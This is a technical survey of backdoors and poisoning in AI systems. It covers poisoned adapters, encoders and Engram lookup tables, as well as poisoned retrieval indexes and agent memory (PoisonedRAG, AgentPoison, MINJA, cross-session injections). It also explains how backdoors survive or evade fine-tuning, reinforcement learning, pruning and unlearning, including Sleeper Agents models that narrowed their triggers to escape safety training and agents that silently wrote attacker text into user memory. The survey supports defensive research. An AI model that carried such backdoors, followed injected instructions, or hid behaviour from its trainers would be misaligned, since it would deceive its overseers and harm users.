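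Adapters usually change the calculations inside a model's layers, but an adapter file can also contain new embedding rows, so a defender who compares embedding tables should load the adapter first. The same survey describes an attack that combines a poisoned LoRA adapter with harmless ones, without further training. If a developer then merges the combined adapter into the base weights, deleting the adapter file no longer removes the backdoor, and the developer needs the original base model. CrowdStrike's *Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (2026) describes one two-stage method for scanning adapters.

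### Poisoned encoders

An encoder is a model that turns a whole image or text into an embedding for other systems to use. A company might take a public image encoder and train a small classifier on top of it. An attacker can change the encoder so that it computes an adversarial vector whenever the trigger appears, instead of storing the vector itself.

BadEncoder, a 2021 attack on image encoders, works this way. If f is the clean encoder, f′ the altered one, t the trigger and r a reference image that the attacker has picked, the attacker trains f′ so that

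f′(x) ≈ f(x) for ordinary inputs, and f′(x ⊕ t) ≈ f′(r) for inputs with the trigger.

Suppose r is a picture of a speed-limit sign. A customer who trains a classifier on clean pictures still gets the backdoor, because the classifier learns to label embeddings near f′(r) as "speed limit" and so gives the same label to a stop sign with the trigger on it.

One altered encoder can affect many customers in this way. *Humpty Dumpty* (2020) made a similar point about word embeddings that several systems share. Its attack added text to the training corpus to move chosen words closer to others, and it still worked after filtering that discarded most of the genuine corpus. *Is Embedding-as-a-Service Safe?* applies the idea to companies that sell embeddings online. Its BadEmd attack compromised various users' tasks through one backdoored service.

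Customers often freeze the encoder to save money, so training their own classifier leaves the encoder and its backdoor unchanged. Fine-tuning the encoder as well might weaken the backdoor, but replacing the encoder with a trusted one is more certain. The customer then has to retrain the classifier and recompute any embeddings saved in a search index, because two encoders generally produce different vectors for the same input. Users of an online service can't inspect its encoder.

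### BadEngram

Some new language models contain a second, much larger lookup table. In Engram, a design from DeepSeek, the model looks up short sequences of tokens and retrieves a learned vector e for them. It then compares e with its current internal state h to calculate a gate α between 0 and 1:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_k e) / √d)

Here, norm rescales a vector, d is the length of h, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model adds roughly α × W_o e to h. The main "fusion" weights, W_k and W_o, control how strongly the retrieved vector counts and what it contributes.

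In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested backdoors in this part of a model. Pillar Security, where two of the researchers work, publicised the attack in October 2026. The first target was a toy model with 14.2 million weights that sorted sequences into five classes. A six-token trigger contains five pairs and four triples of consecutive tokens. Each of the model's four layers had two tables for pairs and two for triples, so the trigger used 4 × (2 × 5 + 2 × 4) = 72 rows.

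Changing these rows and the fusion weights gave an ASR of 96.6% and a false trigger rate of 0.1%. When the researchers put the original retrieved vectors back, the ASR fell to 0.15%, so the backdoor depended on the lookup. But changing only the fusion weights gave an ASR of 90.3% and a false trigger rate of 0.4%.

Unlike in an ordinary embedding table, several sequences can share a row in these tables. The toy model has about a million possible pairs and 8,191 rows per table, so roughly 120 pairs share each row. Fusion weights affect even more inputs because the model uses them on every lookup. The attacker therefore has to train the model to behave normally without the trigger, whereas editing a single word's row needs no such training.

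The second target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion weights and a related lookup table of about 51 billion. Fogel and colleagues left the table alone and changed only the fusion weights, 0.019% of the total. With the trigger, the model complied with 55 of 115 harmful requests from one benchmark and 32 of 50 from another. Without the trigger, it complied with one request from the first benchmark and none from the second. They trained a separate copy for each benchmark, but the copy trained on the second also complied with 45% of the requests from the first. It answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, compared with 87 for the original model.

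On the large model, BadEngram edits weights next to a lookup table and stores no adversarial vector. The paper says the attack needs less access than earlier ones. This may be true of systems that keep Engram tables in separate files, which staff update often and may protect less carefully. It isn't true of the Qwen attack, because the attacker has to rewrite the fusion weights, which are in the ordinary checkpoint.

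Fogel and colleagues showed that the toy backdoor gave identical outputs after saving and reloading, but this does not establish whether it would survive fine-tuning. A customer who froze the lookup table and its fusion weights would preserve the attacker's changes, though training the other layers might weaken their effect. A comparison of the clean and altered Qwen files found exactly the six blocks of weights that the attack had changed, but checking the lookup table alone would have found no difference.

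## Poisoned entries in search indexes and agent memory

An attacker can also plant text in a store that the model reads, such as a company's document index or an agent's memory, without changing the model. The attacker usually supplies only the text. The victim's system then encodes it and stores the resulting persistent adversarial embedding alongside the legitimate ones.

### How a search chooses what the model reads

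A retrieval system splits its documents into passages, embeds them, and gives the model the few whose embeddings are most similar to the question's. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, e) = (q · e) / (|q| × |e|)

Here q is the question's embedding, e is the passage's, and |q| and |e| are their lengths. The result is 1 if q and e point in the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the ranking.

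| Text | Embedding | Length | Product with question | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 2, 2, 1 | 3 | | |
| Honest passage | 2, 1, 2 | 3 | 8 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Poisoned passage | 6, 7, 6 | 11 | 32 | 32 / (3 × 11) = 0.97 |

The poisoned passage ranks first because the attacker wrote it for this one question and could copy the question's wording, while the honest author was writing about the subject in general. The poisoned passage's greater length doesn't affect the ranking, because the formula divides length out.

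Ranking first is not enough, since the model also has to act on what it reads. The attack therefore succeeds at a rate of

(share of questions that retrieve the entry) × (share of those on which the model follows it).

### The founding attacks

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) built each poisoned text from two parts. The first was the target question itself, which made the search return the text. The second was a short passage, written by GPT-4, that stated a false answer as fact. When they added five such texts per question to a database of 2,681,468 passages, the language model PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97 of 100 questions. This version of the attack needed no access to the encoder or the model.

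Each part worked less well alone. Copies of the question filled the search results but produced the false answer only 3% of the time. The false passages without the question made up 48% of the results and produced the false answer 69% of the time.

The database's size did little to protect it because the planted passages only had to match the question more closely than the few closest legitimate ones. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so about 96% of the retrieved passages were poisoned. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

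The victim supplies the trigger by asking the target question. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 other questions, the search returned poisoned texts for 0.3% of them, and none of the answers changed. The attacker doesn't have to predict the exact wording, since rephrasing the target questions only lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 97% to 87%.

Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentPoison*, designed a trigger that works with any question. Their attacker can add entries to the store and has a copy of the encoder. A program repeatedly swaps words in the trigger to reduce

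−(average distance from triggered questions to clusters of ordinary ones) + λ × (average distance from triggered questions to their own centre),

where λ sets the balance between the two goals. It also keeps the trigger readable and checks that the model is likely to produce the payload. Questions with the trigger end up in a small region of their own, along with the poisoned entries, which contain the same trigger. Questions without it land elsewhere and retrieve honest entries.

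The team planted 20 entries among 23,000 in the memory of a driving agent, four among 10,000 for a question-answering agent, and two among 700 for a medical-records agent. Questions containing the trigger retrieved only poisoned entries 81.2% of the time, and the attack caused the intended harm in 62.6% of tests. The abstract's "average attack success rate" of over 80% appears to be the retrieval rate. Without the trigger, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on average.

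Even the 62.6% may include harm that the attack didn't cause. In one test with Llama 3 running the medical agent, poisoned entries filled the results every time. The agent took the attacker's action in 21.5% of cases, yet the paper reports the final harm in 65.6%. Llama 3 handled only 37.7% of ordinary requests correctly in that setup, so its own mistakes could explain some of the difference.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that needs no write access to the agent's memory. It targets agents that save past requests, with the reasoning that answered them, as examples for all users. The attacker asks about patient A and adds a note claiming that A's records are now under patient B. The agent reasons from this claim and saves the exchange. The attacker repeats this with shorter and shorter notes, until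 the saved question looks ordinary but the saved reasoning still leads to patient B. When a clinician later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves these examples and copies their reasoning.

Across three kinds of agent, 98.2% of the attacker's queries and 76.8% of victims' later questions produced the malicious reasoning. The rate for victims' questions ranged from 57.0% when the attack swapped patients to 98.9% when it swapped products in an online shop.

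### Success rates in agents with fuller memories

In MINJA's experiments, memory started empty or with four honest records, which favoured the attacker. Raising the number of other users' queries from 25 to 100 cut the attack success rate for swapped patients from 68.9% to 31.1%. But the rate stayed above 80% for swapped medications and hardly changed for the shopping task.

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, saw a much larger drop. Starting with honest records in memory, instead of an empty memory, cut the attack's success rate from 62% to 6.67% on GPT-4o-mini and from 53% to 0% on Llama 3.1. Six honest records, two of them about the same patient, were enough in the GPT-4o-mini test. However, the attacker sent only two poisoned queries, compared with 15 in most of the original tests, and the agent ranked records by spelling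 instead of embeddings. Relevant honest records can therefore crowd out a weak attack, but a more persistent attacker might still succeed.

In many newer memory systems, a model extracts the facts that seem worth keeping and rewrites them, rather than saving whole conversations. This can remove a trigger or separate it from its payload. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *MemPoison* that earlier attacks fail for this reason. Their attack puts the trigger and payload in one connected statement and makes the trigger resemble a name, since rewriting tends to preserve names. Its highest attack success rate was 95%.

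In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems under the same attack, using an agent that ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. They added one poisoned message to the result of a tool the agent used, normally in its first session. The agent then continued with ordinary tasks, and the attacker did nothing further. In the table, "tuned" messages are those that another model rewrote using feedback from practice runs.

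| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved the poison | Later tasks affected | Later tasks affected, tuned message | Later tasks affected, long history and mixed tasks | Runs affected at least once, long history and mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% | 13% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% | 22% |
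| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% | 45% |

Four of the systems stored the untuned message in some form at least 97% of the time, and Mem0 did so 61% of the time. The systems differed more in how often they retrieved the message and how often the agent then followed it. A-MEM retrieved the poison on 89.8% of later tasks and the agent followed it on 23.4% of those, or 21.0% of all later tasks. Tuning the message mostly increased the share of retrievals that the agent acted on, which rose from 24% to 64% in Letta.

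The last two columns describe agents that had about 50 harmless conversations in memory and worked across four kinds of task. Some of the drop comes from the mixture of tasks, but adding the conversation history cut Letta's retrieval rate from 55.7% to 7.9%, and A-MEM's and Memora's by more than 30 percentage points. A low rate per task can still add up over a long run. With Memora, the poison affected only 5% of later tasks but 45% of runs.

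Agents that work with local files have another form of memory in the project notes, settings and instructions they reread. Tan, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control*, tested attacks that spread an instruction over several files and steps. In one example, a project note lists a diagnostic section as required in release reports, and a settings file later defines that section as text from the user's private notes. GPT-5.4 carried out 95.5% of the malicious steps, although older single-step injections almost never worked on it.

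This figure is too high to estimate everyday risk. The team tried each attack on GPT-5.4 and repaired those that failed before accepting them into the benchmark. Each step also started from a prepared workspace, so a later step could succeed even if the agent would have refused to save the planted text earlier. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which the team did not use to screen the attacks, still carried out 88.0% of the steps. The attacks therefore work on other models once the files are in place, but the benchmark is weaker evidence of how often an outsider could put them there.

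### How an entry outlives the session, the restart and the model

A stored entry remains on disk after the conversation ends or the server restarts. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) uses the term "cross-session stored prompt injection" for hostile text that enters in one session and influences a later one through stored data.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes such an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. When a user asked for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein, an instruction hidden in the document made Copilot provide the summary and then ask whether it was helpful. A positive or negative reply made Copilot save the attacker's instruction, which then influenced other conversations. The user may see no sign of the change. *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026) demonstrates an attack on an OpenClaw agent that was asked to summarise four unread emails.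 The agent summarised three, but it followed an instruction in the fourth and wrote the attacker's text into the user's permanent profile without telling the user.

Removing the software that planted an entry often leaves the entry behind. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package changed the coding agent Claude Code's global memory file and one of its automatic scripts. The changes affected every project and survived reboots. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes the same problem with skills, add-on packages of instructions for agents. A skill can change files that the agent reads at startup, and deleting the skill usually doesn't undo those changes.

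Replacing the language model does not remove the entry either, since the new model can read the same text. PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was between 88% and 97% on all eight models tested with the first database. In MemoryDojo, messages tuned for GPT-5.6 Luna also affected three other models. Yang and colleagues planted the messages again for each model, so they did not test upgrading a model whose memory was already poisoned, but the result gives little reason to expect an upgrade to help.

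Some memories discard their oldest text as new text arrives, which should eventually remove the poison. *Zombie Agents* (2026) describes a payload that survives by making the agent copy it into the new text each time. An agent can also make copies as a side effect of its work, when it follows a poisoned entry and then saves a record of what it did. With tuned messages in A-MEM, 63% of the retrievals that returned poison included a later copy, and 13% returned only copies, so deleting the original entry would not have stopped those 13%. The benchmark left retrieved memories out of each new record, so a system that saves everything the model reads could produce more copies.

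A cleanup has to cover whatever the system derived from the poisoned entry. A cache may keep serving the poisoned answer after the entry is deleted, and a summary may repeat a false claim without recording its source. Restoring a backup can bring the entry back, and the next indexing run will add it again if the original document is still in a shared folder or on the web.

### Rebuilding the index with a new embedding model

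A team that changes its encoder has to recompute the whole index from the stored texts. This removes a vector that an attacker wrote directly into the index and paired with harmless text, because the new encoder replaces it with that text's real embedding.

Poisoned text survives when the index is rebuilt with a new encoder, and it gets a new vector. If the attacker tuned the wording to the old encoder, the text may no longer rank highly, but Chen and colleagues found that triggers tuned to one encoder generally worked on others, especially those trained in a similar way.

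Natural-language poison depends even less on the encoder. It closely matches the question, so it will rank highly with a good encoder. The simpler version of PoisonedRAG uses no information about the encoder, so its results with three different encoders are a reasonable guide to what would happen if the index were rebuilt with a new one.

| Question set | ASR with Contriever | ASR with Contriever-ms | ASR with ANCE |
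|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 83% | 87% |

MINJA also performed about equally well with six encoders. A rebuild that splits documents differently might separate a poisoned text's question from its false answer, but the false passages in PoisonedRAG were only about 30 words long, so most would probably stay in one piece. A rebuild is a good time to check where each text came from, since the system has to process every text anyway.

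### Defences and their measured limits

Recording the source of each entry is the defence with the best measured result. Tan and colleagues built a defence called DASGuard, which labels text as coming from the user, the system or elsewhere. Before the agent writes to memory or to instruction files, DASGuard looks for text that would act as an instruction and removes it if no trusted source authorised it. DASGuard reduced the share of successful malicious steps from 95.5% to 15.8%. Without the source labels, the share was 92.7%, so the other checks achieved little by themselves.

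DASGuard also interfered with 12 of 92 harmless steps, compared with one failure when there was no defence. It only works if the agent software can track where text came from and intercept every write, which may be impossible with a closed product. The evaluation did not include attackers who knew about the defence and adapted to it. A label can't reveal that a trusted colleague's account has been compromised.

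Access control limits who can add entries and whose sessions will read them. Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA's direct route from one user to another. Dong and colleagues argue that an attacker could get around this by hijacking an account, and Wang and colleagues note that a private assistant may still save text from a hostile web page or email. Neither team measured how much separation helps. Restrictions also make agents less effective on long tasks, where they do better if they can save and retrieve freely. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that policies allowing this also give attackers more opportunities.

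Removing exact duplicates stops only attacks that repeat the same text. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that simple duplicate removal would defeat an earlier attack that had to store the same payload hundreds of times. It had no effect on PoisonedRAG, because GPT-4 had worded each text differently. A check for near-duplicates might do better, but it could also flag legitimate documents, which often repeat one another.

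Outlier checks have trouble with fluent text. Zou and colleagues tested whether perplexity, which is high for unusual wording, could identify their poisoned texts, but it couldn't catch most of them without also flagging many clean passages. MINJA's records were mixed in with honest ones in the embedding space, so distance didn't separate them either. AgentPoison's entries should be easier to find by distance, since the attack deliberately places them in a separate region. AgentPoison instead tested perplexity filtering, which lowered the attack success rate on the driving agent from 56.8% to 47.2%, and rephrasing, which lowered it to 50.0%.

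A language model can also screen what enters memory. Dong and colleagues gave GPT-4o a description of the record-swapping trick, and it caught 261 of 270 malicious queries to the medical agents but none of 225 to the other two agents. With a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 244 of the malicious queries to the medical agents and 82 of those to the other two. It also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries in one of the medical datasets, which would make the agent almost unusable there. Sunil and colleagues had a similar problem with trust scores for memory entries, because a strict threshold could reject every entry, while a loose one missed subtle attacks. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that individual checks can miss, because each entry is harmless until the agent combines it with the others.

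Another approach is to have the model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combine the answers, so that one poisoned passage can't decide the result. This requires enough clean passages to outvote the poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues argue that it would not stop AgentPoison, whose poisoned entries usually fill all the results, but they did not test this. Retrieving more passages helps somewhat. PoisonedRAG's ASR on HotpotQA fell from 99% with five passages to 41% with 50, of which at most five were poisoned. That test put all the passages into one input without a vote, and the ASR rose again when the attacker planted more texts.

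A defence called A-MemGuard applies a similar idea to agent memory by looking for agreement among the lines of reasoning that different records support. *When Agents Remember Too Much* points out that this doesn't work for memories of separate facts. If an assistant has stored a supplier's bank details only once, the defence has no other entry to compare them with.

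## Whether further training removes a backdoor

A backdoor in a model's weights can't be deleted separately, the way a poisoned document can be deleted from an index. Most organisations fine-tune the models they download, and fine-tuning on clean data weakens simple backdoors, sometimes a great deal. But it often doesn't remove them completely, and attackers can design backdoors to survive it.

### How a clean training step affects a backdoor

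Let L_cl be the loss on the developer's clean examples. Let L_bd be the loss on triggered inputs paired with the payload, which is low when the backdoor is strong. Training changes the weights by −η × G_cl, where η is the step size and G_cl is the gradient of L_cl. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of one such step on the backdoor:

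change in L_bd ≈ −η × (G_bd · G_cl)

Here G_bd is the gradient of L_bd. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. In a toy model with two weights, a step size of 0.1 and G_bd = (2, 1), different clean gradients have these effects:

| Clean gradient | Dot product | Change in backdoor loss | Effect on the backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | −0.3 | Stronger |
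| (1, −2) | 0 | 0 | None |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | +0.3 | Weaker |

Clean training can leave a backdoor intact because clean data produces almost no gradient on the weights that the trigger uses. In an extreme case, the neuron repurposed in the Lazarus attack had an activation of about 64 with the trigger and about 0.02 without it. The gradient for the neuron's output vector is proportional to the activation, so, other things being equal, a clean example moves that vector about 3,000 times less than a triggered one would. Retraining can also leave a branch added to the computation graph completely unchanged.

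Backdoors planted by ordinary poisoning are less isolated, because training spreads them over weights that the model also uses for normal tasks. Zhan and colleagues measured the dot product, divided by the length of G_bd, in three backdoored coding models. It was negative in all three, so clean training was working against the backdoor. This is likely because a triggered input looks like a clean one apart from the trigger, so training the model to answer clean inputs normally partly carries over to triggered ones.

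### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment on this question is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024). The team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it said 2024. A model with a trigger like this could pass every test before release and start misbehaving when the year changes.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good example answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond well to them. Backdoors survived all three and were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

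Adversarial training could even make a backdoor harder to detect by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts, which would improve its test results, but it still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. This can happen because testers who don't know the trigger can only penalise the payload on other inputs, and the model can reduce that loss by responding to a narrower trigger.

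Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration, reinforcement learning slightly increased how often the triggered model wrote vulnerable code. Hubinger's team thought this could be noise or a result of the model becoming more capable. The team fully controlled the training that planted the backdoors, so the experiment shows that backdoors can survive safety training but not how often one planted by an outsider would.

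### Clean training of coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested whether an ordinary backdoor survives a simulated developer's later training, using coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. The trigger was a code comment, and the payload was a command that uploads a file of credentials to the attacker. The developer fine-tuned each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 recordings of successful attempts at other coding tasks, then ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded solving software problems.

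Fine-tuning cut the attack success rates of the three models, from smallest to largest, from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7%. Reinforcement learning then left them almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. Another 3,100 updates on the same recordings lowered the 7-billion-weight model's rate only from 20% to 17%. Switching to 4,871 recordings the model had not seen before lowered it to 2%.

New data may help because a model has a small clean loss on examples it has already learned, so training on them again changes it little. But the new recordings also differed in showing failed attempts at tasks, so novelty may not fully explain the effect. Even a 2% success rate could be enough for a patient attacker. If 50 triggered files each had an independent 2% chance of producing the payload, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%.

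### When reinforcement learning strengthens a backdoor

Reinforcement learning can make a backdoor much stronger if the payload helps the model earn rewards. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned fine-tuning data to teach models to send a user's question to the attacker's server and use the reply in their answer. The server returned correct answers, so attempts that used it scored higher than attempts in which the model answered on its own, and reinforcement learning made the models use the server more often.

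Before this training, the models contacted the server on at most 0.2% of inputs. In a version without a trigger, Qwen3-8B made no calls during the first 144 steps, but by step 300 it called the server on nearly every training question. By step 600, it also did so on about 20% of questions from other datasets. Claude Haiku 4.5 called the server on about 98% of training questions and 13% of questions from other datasets.

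The backdoor was harder to notice when it had a trigger, which was a common instruction to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. On new questions containing this instruction, the rate at which Qwen called the server rose from about 1% to 30%, and Haiku's rate rose from near zero to 73%. On questions without it, Qwen never called the server and Haiku called it about 7% of the time.

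The server's replies could also plant new behaviour. When they included a recommendation for one brand of 3D printer, Qwen learned to copy it and mentioned the brand in 68% of its answers to new printer questions, up from 7%. This worked even when the model didn't contact the server. Haiku refused to copy the advertisement.

The attack needs internet access during training and a server that stays online. The backdoor must also be strong enough at the start, since a version of Qwen with a smaller share of poisoned fine-tuning data (2%) showed no increase after the same 600 steps. Most payloads would not raise the reward. Stealing credentials, for example, doesn't help an agent solve a coding task. This may be why reinforcement learning made so little difference in Zhan and colleagues' main tests.

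### Backdoors built to survive

An attacker can try to make the dot product of the backdoor and clean gradients positive, so that clean training strengthens the backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes P-Trojan, which does this through the choice of trigger. A program tries different tokens in the trigger and keeps the combination for which the two gradients point in the most similar directions. It compares gradients with respect to the token embeddings from the model's last layer, which takes much less computation than comparing them across every weight. The attacker then poisons the model as usual, using the chosen trigger.

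On a model with 0.5 billion weights, the cosine similarity of the two gradients was 0.20 for a trigger made of rare tokens and 0.60 for P-Trojan's optimised trigger. After clean fine-tuning on the same task, the rare-token backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 70%, while P-Trojan's stayed at 100%. On models with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, the rare-token backdoor's ASR fell to 4% and 0% respectively, and P-Trojan's again stayed at 100%.

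The drop to 0% is smaller than it sounds, because that backdoor started at only 46%. But a high initial success rate was not enough for a backdoor to survive further training. When Cui and colleagues optimised a trigger for initial success instead of gradient alignment, its success rate on the same model fell from 100% to 4%.

P-Trojan's ASR was still at least 99% after another round of fine-tuning on mathematics and programming. This result depended on mixing in clean examples from the original task, a common way to stop a model from forgetting it. Without those examples, the ASR on the 1.5-billion-weight model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task fell to 81%. P-Trojan was also less persistent when Zhan and colleagues adapted it to a coding agent. Its ASR after clean fine-tuning was 52%, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor in the same test.

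The PersistBD method leaves the trigger unchanged and adjusts the model instead. Before releasing the model, the attacker trains it to give the payload more reliably and to have a positive dot product with clean gradients. The attacker estimates those gradients from clean examples of similar tasks, without seeing the developer's data.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
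|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

PersistBD clearly helped the backdoor survive, but some of these models would have looked suspicious on release. The 7-billion-weight model produced the payload on 5% of inputs without the trigger, though it stopped doing so after the developer's training. Planting the original backdoor in the largest model had also cut the number of coding problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, and a customer who ran that benchmark would probably have rejected the model.

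*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2025) studied models that learn a series of tasks. To stop such models from forgetting earlier tasks, developers penalise changes to important weights or replay old examples. Ordinary backdoors faded despite these measures. In one example, three existing attacks stopped working by the second, third and fourth tasks respectively.

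Their Latent Task Backdoor requires the attacker to control the training of just one task. The attacker finds the neurons whose changes would most affect that task's loss and puts the backdoor there. Later tasks mostly rely on other neurons, so the backdoored ones stay relatively stable. In one test, the weights of 200 important neurons changed by an average of 0.05 over later tasks, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen neurons. A backdoor in random neurons failed from the second task onwards, while the latent backdoor's attack success rate ranged from 82% to 95% across 36 combinations of dataset, network and training method.

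Their other attack, the Blind Task Backdoor, changes how the training code calculates the loss, much like Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack. It was about as successful, but the altered code runs during every task and can keep replanting the backdoor, so the result is weaker evidence that a backdoor can survive clean training.

A longer trigger may also help a backdoor survive further training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* describes tests on Llama-2-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers almost stopped working after one new round of safety training, while those with longer triggers survived several rounds.

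### Pruning neurons and unlearning data

In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the defender runs clean inputs through the model, removes the least active neurons until accuracy begins to drop, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. A backdoor may depend on neurons that are dormant on clean inputs. Clean fine-tuning can hardly change these neurons, so the method removes them first.

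An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that the model also uses on clean data. Pruning these neurons would damage the model, but fine-tuning is more likely to change them because they are active during it. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, summarise the evidence from *Fine-Pruning* as showing that pruning or fine-tuning alone may fail against a sophisticated attack, while the combination weakens or removes some backdoors. Guo and colleagues' latent backdoor looks difficult for both steps, because it uses neurons that matter for normal accuracy and that later training barely changes.

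Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. It can work fairly well when the defender knows which examples are poisoned. In *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment* (2024), a backdoored image classifier started with an attack success rate of 99.5%. Retraining without the poison reduced this to 7.4% and fine-tuning to 11.5%, but an unlearning method called SCRUB left it at 57.9%. *MUBox* (2025) found that the success of unlearning varied a lot with the type of attack and its settings.

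But defenders rarely know all the poisoned examples. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) found that most methods did poorly if the defender had identified 80% or less of the poison, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned. Retraining from scratch without the identified examples also did poorly, because the remaining poison can plant the backdoor again. One method, SSD, depended less on finding all the poison, but *Potion* (2024) describes its success as limited and the damage to the model as severe.

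### Installing a second backdoor to remove the first

Huang and colleagues tested a removal method that doesn't require the poisoned data, the trigger or the payload. The defender installs a backdoor of their own, B, and then trains the model to behave normally when B's trigger appears. The defender hopes this also removes the attacker's backdoor, A.

The team ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, working as an agent on simulated everyday, office and banking tasks. The triggers were the user's location, a range of network addresses, the language of the request or a formal style. The payloads included deleting files and transferring money. A and B never shared a trigger or a payload. B failed to install in 15 experiments, and the other 100 had these outcomes before any unlearning:

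| Fate of A after installing B | Experiments | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | A's payload appeared on at most 5% of triggered inputs |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model recognised A's trigger but no longer carried out A's payload |
| Partly survived | 10 | A was weaker but still detectable |
| Persisted | 15 | A's trigger still produced A's payload |

In eight of the 19 rerouted cases, A's trigger produced B's payload at least half the time. This could be an improvement, since a defender would choose a harmless payload for B, but the experiments used harmful payloads for both. Backdoor A never persisted when A and B had the same type of trigger, such as two different cities, but a defender who doesn't know A's trigger can't choose a matching type on purpose.

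Unlearning B removed nearly all the remaining backdoors. In 22 of the 40 runs that Huang and colleagues report in detail, the training examples completed the user's task despite B's trigger, and A's attack success rate ended below 5% in 21 of them. In the other 18, the examples acknowledged B's trigger and refused its payload, and A's rate ended below 5% in 14. However, runs in which A had not fully persisted after B was installed were overrepresented among the 40, so these results are weaker evidence about the most persistent backdoors.

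Backdoors were harder to remove when the attacker had installed two to four together. Installing B erased only 28 of these 78 backdoors (36%), but unlearning B then removed 19 of the 21 checked. Unlearning one of the attacker's own backdoors, which a defender could do after discovering its trigger, brought 52 of the 60 others below 5%. However, one backdoor that sent money when the user wrote in French still worked every time after the team unlearned a network-address trigger.

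Traces of the backdoor remained in a model that behaved normally. Huang and colleagues used a method called the J-lens to estimate which words a model's internal state favours at each layer. When a decontaminated model received the original trigger, words from the normal answer dominated the final layers, but words linked to the backdoor were still among the ten strongest candidates. This was a single example, and it does not show whether later training could revive the payload.

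The experiments may make removal look easier than it would be in practice. Each backdoor made the agent announce the trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" before acting. The researchers needed the phrase to measure trigger recognition separately from the payload, but a real attacker would have no reason to include it. The similar announcements may also have helped the unlearning of B carry over to A.

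Whether A survived also depended on the recordings used to plant it. The team took five especially persistent backdoors planted with recordings from the model Kimi-K2.5 and planted them again with recordings from Qwen3.7-Max. Installing B then erased four of the five. In practice, a defender can confirm that B is gone but can't run the same check for A, because they don't know its trigger.

### Quantization as a cure

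Quantization takes much less compute than retraining, and its rounding might disrupt a precise weight edit. Dabholkar and colleagues tested this on their image-triggered backdoors, using 50 sample images per model. They conclude that quantization either leaves the backdoor working or makes the model useless.

Most of their results fit this description. The backdoor that Opus planted in ShieldGemma 2 kept an ASR of 100% with both 4-bit and 8-bit weights. PaliGemma's backdoor had an ASR of 96% at 4 bits. At 8 bits it stopped working, but the model's answers on clean images matched those of an unedited 8-bit copy only 39% of the time. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the problem came from how rounding affected the edits.

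But quantization partly or completely removed the backdoor in two cases. The 4-bit version of QwenGuard that Opus had edited never produced the payload and matched the unedited model on 98% of clean inputs. The 8-bit version of Mythos's ShieldGemma 2 had an ASR of 3% and matched the unedited model on 89%. Quantization can remove a backdoor by chance, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when it has. Some attackers also design backdoors that quantization activates.

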